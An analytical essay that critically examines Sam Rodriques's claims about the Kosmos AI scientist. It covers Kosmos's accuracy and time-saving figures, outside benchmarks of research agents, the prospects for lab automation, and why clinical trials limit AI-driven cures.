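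Kosmos proposed that the protective version of this variant makes the protein ATF3 bind more strongly, which would close up nearby DNA in the pancreas and change the activity of SSR1, a gene involved in insulin secretion. The evidence for ATF3 was weak. It regulates two of the five genes near the variant (p = 0.042), but it was one of 12 candidate proteins. In 12 independent tests of proteins with no effect, at least one would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance about 46% of the time, unless the analysis corrected for multiple tests.

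The team checked the proposal against other databases but did not test it in the lab. One database contained a prediction that the DNA around the variant regulates SSR1, and another linked SSR1, but no other nearby gene, to diabetes. This is decent support for SSR1 but little evidence about ATF3. Rodriques also told Hard Fork that the variant was "not in a gene", whereas Mitchener and colleagues call it a missense variant, which changes the protein a gene encodes. The difference matters because the altered protein might lower the risk by itself, without SSR1. Rodriques thought the finding was unlikely to lead to a new drug target.

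### Six months of work in a day

Edison claims that one Kosmos run does what would take a scientist six months. In *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) reported showing the results to seven scientists who were trying the system and asking how long they would have taken to reach the same conclusions. The average answer was 6.14 months. Rodriques and Hinks called such estimates "intrinsically suspect" and offered two checks. One was that the findings Kosmos reproduced had each taken people about four months, though not necessarily full time. On Hard Fork, Rodriques described the six-month figure as if it came from this comparison rather than the survey of scientists.

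They also estimated how long the work in a run would take a person. Reading 1,500 papers at 15 minutes each would take 375 hours, and the 166 analyses in an average run would take 332 hours at two hours each. The total is 707 hours, or about 4.1 months of full-time work.

This calculation measures how much work Kosmos did, which may be far more than a person would have needed to do. A specialist already knows most of the relevant papers and can drop a poor line of analysis early. If a specialist could have reached the same conclusion with 300 papers and 50 analyses, the work would have taken 175 hours, or one month. Rodriques and Hinks wrote that Kosmos often "goes down rabbit holes", and the work it does there counts towards the 4.1 months.

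All three estimates also leave out the work before and after a run. People gathered and cleaned the data and put them into a form Kosmos could use. For an Alzheimer's dataset, they had already arranged the samples along a timeline of the disease. Edison often runs Kosmos several times on one objective, and someone has to read all the reports. Rodriques compared Kosmos with the last six months of his PhD in 2019, which he spent at his desk analysing a huge dataset and reading papers. That is a reasonable description of the work Kosmos might replace, but it doesn't cover a six-month project that includes experiments.

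### About 80 percent right

Rodriques told Hard Fork that Kosmos is right about 80% of the time. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked experts to confirm or refute each one by their own analysis or reading, without seeing Kosmos's code or sources. The results depended heavily on the kind of statement. The counts below are the whole numbers that fit the paper's percentages.

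| Kind of statement | Confirmed | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Rodriques and Hinks wrote that 79.4% of Kosmos's "conclusions" are accurate, but most of the 102 statements in the sample report a calculation or a paper's finding. Interpretations are closer to what a scientist would call a conclusion, and Kosmos got just over half of those right. The sample included only 19 interpretations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

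Errors also accumulate when a conclusion depends on several statements. If it needs five, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, the probability that it holds is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The diabetes mechanism is roughly such a chain. The variant has to be the cause, ATF3 has to bind more strongly, the DNA has to close up, SSR1 has to change, and that change has to lower the risk. The probability is higher than 33% if one mistake in the data would spoil all five statements, so that they tend to be wrong together. If the five are instead separate pieces of evidence for the same point, and any one would be enough, the conclusion is much more likely to be right than any single statement.

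Rodriques responds to worries about errors by saying that people have to check human work too. He guessed that a colleague sent off to do the same job would be right about as often, and said that checking is always faster than producing the work. No human reports went through the same test, so his comparison with a colleague remains a guess. He is probably right about the speed of checking for most statements. A Kosmos report has three or four "discovery narratives" of about 25 claims each, or 75 to 100 claims. At an hour per claim, checking them all would take 75 to 100 hours, far less than 707 hours, and would find 15 to 21 wrong claims if the overall error rate held. But an hour isn't enough to check an interpretation that only a new experiment can settle, and those are the statements Kosmos most often gets wrong.

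The figure of 10,000 "novel scientific findings" in the Milken Institute's biography of Rodriques has the same problem. The biography doesn't define a finding or give the number that anyone has validated. If each claim in a narrative counts, 100 to 133 reports would produce 10,000 findings. If only whole narratives count, it would take at least 2,500 reports. About 4,200 of the findings would be wrong if they are as reliable as Kosmos's interpretations, and about 1,450 if they are as reliable as its data analysis. The total shows that people use Kosmos a lot, but it doesn't measure how many discoveries they have made with it.

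### Tests of research agents by outsiders

In *AstaBench*, Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) tested 57 agents for the Allen Institute for AI. The hardest part of their test asks an agent to complete a whole research project on AI or language processing. Agents completed up to about 70% of the individual steps but finished every step in only about 1% of projects. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026), which describes a later attempt at these projects, says each has 10 to 15 steps and attributes the low completion rate to compounding failures. This is consistent with a 70% success rate per step, which gives about a 3% chance of completing ten steps and 0.5% for 15. At that rate, three to five steps would fail in an average project. A scientist working alongside the agent could repair them, so the result counts mainly against systems meant to work alone.

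A small study from the summer of 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, looked at judgement more directly. They gave an agent the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, with six days, $3,000 in model credits and additional computing power to answer each. The agent did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

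The agent had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. In both runs it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed its approach afterwards, and left more than half of the credits unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with a different model and software had similar results. The test covered only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers.

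The difference in tasks may explain why Kosmos reproduced months of human work while Kirgis and colleagues' agent failed. Kosmos received a dataset that scientists had collected because they already suspected it contained the answer. Kirgis and colleagues' agent had to decide what evidence would settle the question, and it failed at that step. AI research should also be easier than biology for an agent, since the agent can run every experiment on a computer. The study is therefore a reason to doubt that agents can yet direct a biology project, but not that they can analyse its data.

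Biology has few outside tests of this kind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* highlights a protein model with 111 million parameters that beat the previous leaders on a standard test, but predicting how proteins behave is different from reasoning about what to study. The most relevant biology tests come from Edison Scientific. In *Accelerating science at scale*, Edison wrote that its BixBench test had measured whether an agent could analyse data correctly when given explicit instructions, and introduced a version about hypotheses. A newer version, BixBench3, sets tasks the size of a whole research study, and Edison's *Benchmarks* listed 20 models tested on it by 16 October 2026. BixBench3 is closer to what Rodriques forecasts, but Edison both designs the test and sells Kosmos, which it has called "extremely difficult to benchmark".

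### The missing record of how scientists work

Rodriques thinks AI particularly lacks data on how scientists work and talk to each other. A published paper presents a finished argument and leaves out the approaches the team dropped and the team's conversations, such as a colleague saying that a dirty instrument probably caused the effect. An agent trained on papers therefore sees few examples of people giving up on an idea at the right moment, which may be part of why Kosmos pursues irrelevant results and Kirgis and colleagues' agent could not change direction.

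FutureHouse collected a little of this data for Robin. Experts compared pairs of Robin's drug ideas and chose the better one, and the team used their choices to write instructions for a language model that ranks ideas. On average, 7.25 of the model's top ten were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice what chance would give, so a model can learn something about taste from recorded judgements. But when the experts saw the same pair again, they made the same choice only 61% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance, while the model did so 88% of the time. Being more consistent doesn't make the model right more often, so records of scientists' opinions would also need to include how the experiments turned out.

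Zitnik suggests that AI could keep such a record during research, linking each result to the hypothesis that led to it. If laboratories were willing to share their records, this would also help with Rodriques's older complaint about papers that leave out failures.

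## Why he expects laboratories and clinical trials to lag behind

Rodriques expects AI to do the cognitive work of biology long before robots can do the physical work, and he expects clinical trials to stay slow even then. This lag limits how much biology gains from better reasoning. If physical work takes up half of a project's time, an AI that did everything else instantly would cut the project's length by half, and if it takes up 80%, by only a fifth. Good ideas can save more time by reducing the number of experiments needed, but most projects will still need some.

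### Hands, eyes and one-off experiments

One of his reasons is evolutionary. In March 2025 he told Asimov Press that the senses and movement have been evolving since the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago, while human reasoning has had only a few million years, so he was not surprised that machines would match people's reasoning first. When he began thinking about an AI scientist in 2022, he sorted tasks by whether they were easy for people or for machines. Flipping burgers is easy for people and hard for robots, and proving theorems seemed to be the reverse, a pattern roboticists call Moravec's paradox.

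Evolutionary age is only a rough guide to what is hard to automate. Vision is also very old, yet computers have become good at recognising objects in photographs, largely because the internet supplied millions of examples to train on. Robots have no comparable supply of examples of people handling cell cultures. Drawing on conversations with founders and engineers in the field, Mahajan (2026) concluded in *Heuristics for lab robotics, and where its future may go* that laboratory work is very unlike the training data of most robot-control models. If missing data are the main problem, laboratory automation could catch up faster than the evolutionary argument suggests.

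Rodriques also thinks that much laboratory skill is perception. A biologist tilts a tube towards the light at just the right angle to see its contents, which is hard for a robot with a camera. In his own laboratory, a broken gasket leaked a chemical into the cell cultures and interfered with the results. He thinks such a fault would be extremely difficult for a machine without human-like senses to detect, but his team, with human senses, had not known about the leak either.

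His other reason is that single-task robots don't suit the basic research he wants to automate, in which a graduate student may do every experiment once and for the first time. He compares this work to building a car for the first time, which requires a machine shop, whereas a company that makes 100,000 cars can build an assembly line of robots that each do one job. An assembly line can't easily switch to something new, and FutureHouse's own robots could each do only one thing when he spoke to Freethink. He is interested in humanoid robots because they come closer to the way a person works through a series of different experiments.

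### Robots within five years

In that late-2024 interview, Rodriques said he was optimistic that within five years robots would be able to use a laboratory's existing equipment, for example by holding pipettes or putting plates (plastic trays with many small wells for samples) into a centrifuge. That puts this first phase at the end of 2029. But he said biologists also need a robot that can pick up a mouse, anaesthetise it and inject it in the tail vein, and he thought robots were very far from having the dexterity to do this. In December 2025 he told Hard Fork that laboratory robots would be "totally transformative" but that the technology was "not at all there yet", and he gave no new date.

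A machine could already do the injection when he gave that warning. *Development of a Stereo-vision based High-throughput Robotic System* (Ko, Nishiwaki and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that uses two cameras to find the vein, about 0.3 mm wide, and line up the needle with it. The robot succeeded with 26 of 40 mice on the first attempt and with 37 within three. However, each mouse was already in a holder with its tail clamped, and all were nine weeks old and of the same stock. The robot could aim at only one point on the tail, and a skilled technician judged whether each injection had worked. The engineers made a difficult task manageable by keeping almost all the conditions constant, which fits Rodriques's point about machines that do one thing.

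Parts of his first phase exist too, at least in demonstrations. At the company Medra, Mahajan watched a robot arm take a sample from a centrifuge, open the cap and transfer the sample to another vial. Mahajan thinks robots that notice and correct small mistakes, such as a badly fitted pipette tip, are quite close. Robots that could watch a video of a graduate student and carry out the whole procedure seem much further away. The 2029 date therefore looks reasonable for robots that people set up for each task, but much less certain for robots that don't need that help.

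Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, published in the summer of 2026, describes several automated laboratories that are already very fast. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes and tests new materials, with an AI agent proposing the next experiments, and completes rounds of experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But the robots can't always recover from a jammed rack or a spilled sample. When they can't, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed. The laboratory's early claim to have made dozens of new materials needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

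The closest thing in biology to Rodriques's vision is a joint project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which sells robotic carts that scientists can rearrange for different experiments. An OpenAI agent used Ginkgo's robots to run more than 36,000 reactions over several rounds, with the results of each round informing the next. It cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% compared with a published benchmark. The work was unusually easy to automate because the reactions make protein without living cells and were all variations on one procedure. Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, thinks his laboratory's automation is about where Waymo's driverless cars were five years earlier.

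Ant Rowstron, who has worked with the British research agency ARIA on automating discovery, is more optimistic. In the Foresight Institute podcast *What happens when you let an AI run a science lab*, he describes AI scientists running experiments in real laboratories with little human intervention, including work on personalised cancer vaccines designed by AI. If such work is becoming common, "not at all there yet" is already too pessimistic for some kinds of research, though a vaccine is easier to standardise than an experiment on mice.

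### The long tail of laboratory tasks

In a February 2026 blog post, Carroll recalled buying a coconut in the first year of a PhD, cracking it open in the laboratory and filtering the water for an experiment. Coconut water contains substances that help plant cells regrow their walls, but nobody knew all of them, and harsh processing destroyed the effect. Carroll argues that biology has a great many such tasks, each necessary and fiddly but seldom repeated. Carroll expects engineers to automate the common tasks one by one, while most of the rare ones wait until robots can do skilled work in general, such as plumbing. Until then, Carroll expects scientists to spend more of their time on the tasks that are still manual.

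Mahajan's explanation is mainly economic. Engineers could automate most laboratory procedures, but laboratories do not repeat most of them often enough to justify the effort. In his example, an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs 40 hours to set up a new procedure, so the set-up costs $4,000. He hopes that better software could cut the 40 hours to one. The effect on the set-up cost per run depends on the number of runs:

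| Times the laboratory runs the procedure | 40 hours of set-up | One hour of set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $0.40 | $0.01 |
| 50 | $80 | $2 |
| 1 | $4,000 | $100 |

At 50 runs, a person probably costs less than $80 but may not cost less than $2. Writing instructions for a robot is largely cognitive work, so progress in AI reasoning could bring laboratory automation sooner. Rodriques's two timetables are therefore not independent, although cheaper instructions would not give a robot the dexterity to pick up a mouse. Cheaper instructions would matter most in university laboratories. *Automation in the Life Science Research Laboratory* (Holland and Davies, 2020) attributes the lack of automation there partly to how much procedures vary.

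AI can also speed up laboratory work without robots. A laboratory manager who commented on Mahajan's essay attributed success at the bench to 80% preparation, 15% documentation and 5% execution. After two weeks of using an AI agent to draft procedures and keep the laboratory journal, the manager reported getting two to three times as much done. This is one person's early impression, but it suggests that some of what looks like physical work is planning and paperwork.

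Rodriques thinks the difficulty of laboratory work also limits misuse. He told Freethink that in the short term, anyone who wants to do something dangerous in biology still needs a fairly good wet lab and the right chemicals and biological materials. In the long run, he worries that powerful technologies will help bad people do bad things, and he said FutureHouse tests its models for dangerous behaviour before releasing them. He told Asimov Press that the ability to manipulate biology to cure disease can also be used to create very dangerous things. The short-term protection would weaken if the robots he hopes for arrived, or if laboratories that accept experiments over the internet did not check what their customers ordered.

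### What reasoning cannot settle

Better robots would not remove the need for experiments, and neither would better reasoning. Rodriques expects AI to make many discoveries for which the necessary information already exists, and to plan the best possible experiment when it doesn't. His remark that even infinite intelligence would not be enough to cure Alzheimer's was about the second situation. The rule for updating a probability shows why:

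new odds = old odds × L

L is the chance of seeing a result if the hypothesis is right, divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is wrong. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is right, so the odds are 1 to 9, and an experiment comes out positive for 80% of right hypotheses and 20% of wrong ones, so L is 4 for a positive result. One positive result raises the probability from 10% to about 31%, and a second independent one raises it to 64%. But if everything already known fits the hypothesis and its rival equally well, L is 1, and even a perfect reasoner could not use that evidence to raise the probability above 10%. Raising it would take an experiment for which the two hypotheses predict different results.

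Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives an example of how much reasoning can contribute. A team led by José Penadés at Imperial College London spent nearly ten years finding out how certain superbugs pass on resistance to antibiotics. Some acquire tails from viruses and use them to move between host species. Before the team published this finding, Penadés described the problem to Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist agent, which returned five possible explanations within two days and ranked the right one first. Having that idea at the start would have saved the team years, but they would still have needed experiments to find out which of the five was right.

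AI can also reduce the number of experiments needed by choosing them better. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs to test against liver scarring, and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs worked, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are far too few to measure how much better the agent chooses, and Google DeepMind selected both stories to illustrate its own product.

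Mathematics largely avoids this problem, because a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. This helps explain why AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, while its ideas in biology still had to wait for laboratory tests. Even an automated laboratory can't make cells grow faster, and Zitnik expects that AI scientists in biomedicine will have to reason over days to months.

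Rodriques gave a similar explanation on Hard Fork when the hosts asked why AI companies are so keen on mathematics. He said that there is a practically endless supply of things to prove, and that it is easy to tell whether a proof is right and whether a system is improving. He contrasted mathematics with the work of Chai Discovery and Nabla, two companies that use AI to design antibodies from scratch. He considered their work a huge breakthrough but thought the real win would come when regulators approved one of the antibodies for use in people, which might take another five years.

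### Curing all diseases

Hard Fork's hosts also asked Rodriques about predictions, which they attributed to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, that AI will allow us to cure all or most diseases within the next decade or two. Rodriques replied that "a decade is crazy". He called 30 years "very plausible" but added that nobody knows whether it is possible to cure every disease or halt ageing. He said only that people should expect "a humongous leap forward" within 30 years. He did not give his view of 20 years.

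He gave the example of an imaginary drug that completely stops ageing between the ages of 25 and 65. Even if it existed today, he said, nobody would know for about ten years that it worked, because people don't visibly age from one year to the next. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose 10,000 people aged 45 take the drug, another 10,000 take a placebo, and 0.3% of 45-year-olds die each year. An adult's risk of death doubles roughly every eight years, so it would rise in the placebo group but stay at 0.3% in the drug group.

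| Length of trial | Total deaths on placebo | Total deaths on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30 | 30 |
| 5 years | about 180 | 150 |
| 10 years | about 460 | 300 |

After five years, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the drug did nothing. After ten years, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

Rodriques said that testing a drug in people would be slow "even with no regulation". Before a company can give patients the drug and see what happens, it has to manufacture it in large amounts, because "humans are big", and to a high enough standard for human use. It also has to build relationships with doctors who can find patients, and then wait until enough patients agree to take part, which is especially hard for rare diseases. If manufacture and recruitment took two years, a ten-year trial of a drug that already existed in December 2025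 would end in December 2037.

But ageing is an extreme case. A trial can show within weeks that an antibiotic works, so the ageing example is a good argument against curing all diseases in a decade but a weaker one against curing many of them. Amodei also accepts part of Rodriques's argument. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* discusses Amodei's forecast that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and quotes his acknowledgement that experiments are "limited by the speed of the physical world". He and Rodriques disagree largely about how much of the waiting is avoidable.

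Amodei has since suggested that clinical trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo objects in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. About 10% of the drugs that enter clinical trials succeed. If AI doubled that to 20%, companies would need to test five drugs for each success instead of ten, but each trial could last as long as before.

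Teslo's main example is osteoporosis. Results in rats predict patients' responses so well that 83.7% of the final, large trials succeed, compared with an average of about 57.8% across diseases. But these trials must run until enough patients have broken bones. They typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. A much more effective drug could shorten such a trial, because its benefit would show after fewer fractures and researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming. Teslo doesn't regard this as a general solution.

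Rodriques thinks AI could also find insights buried in existing data that help companies choose better trials, so fewer would fail. Trials can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and he told Hard Fork that you are "off your rocker" if you believe companies plan all of them optimally. Teslo blames regulation for slow trials more than Rodriques does. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them, and industry leaders told Teslo informally that patients there begin treatment about twice as fast as in the United States.

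### Biomarkers

Rodriques conceded that he could be wrong if very capable models find biomarkers, biological measurements that show whether a treatment is working long before patients get better or worse. Researchers could then learn from each attempt sooner, and might skip some full trials. He called this "not crazy" and allowed that there may be cures for all diseases in ten years after all. He thought the AI leaders were partly creating hype, and doubted that Altman knew in detail what it takes to scale up drug manufacturing, but he did not accuse them of bad faith.

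Regulators already accept some biomarkers in place of clinical results. According to Teslo, about 92% of US approvals for blood cancer treatments relied on these short-term measures, compared with about half for solid tumours. Osteoporosis trials could measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures, but the effort to qualify it for that use took 12 years. Teslo blames scattered trial data, weak funding and an unclear regulatory process more than scientific difficulty. AI could help combine the data, but companies would have to share them first.

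A biomarker also has to predict what happens to patients, and researchers can confirm this only by following people until it happens. For osteoporosis, they can use the results of earlier trials. For ageing, they could use records of people who grew old without treatment to show that a blood test predicts death. But to find out whether a drug that improves the test result also delays death, they would have to run at least one long trial.
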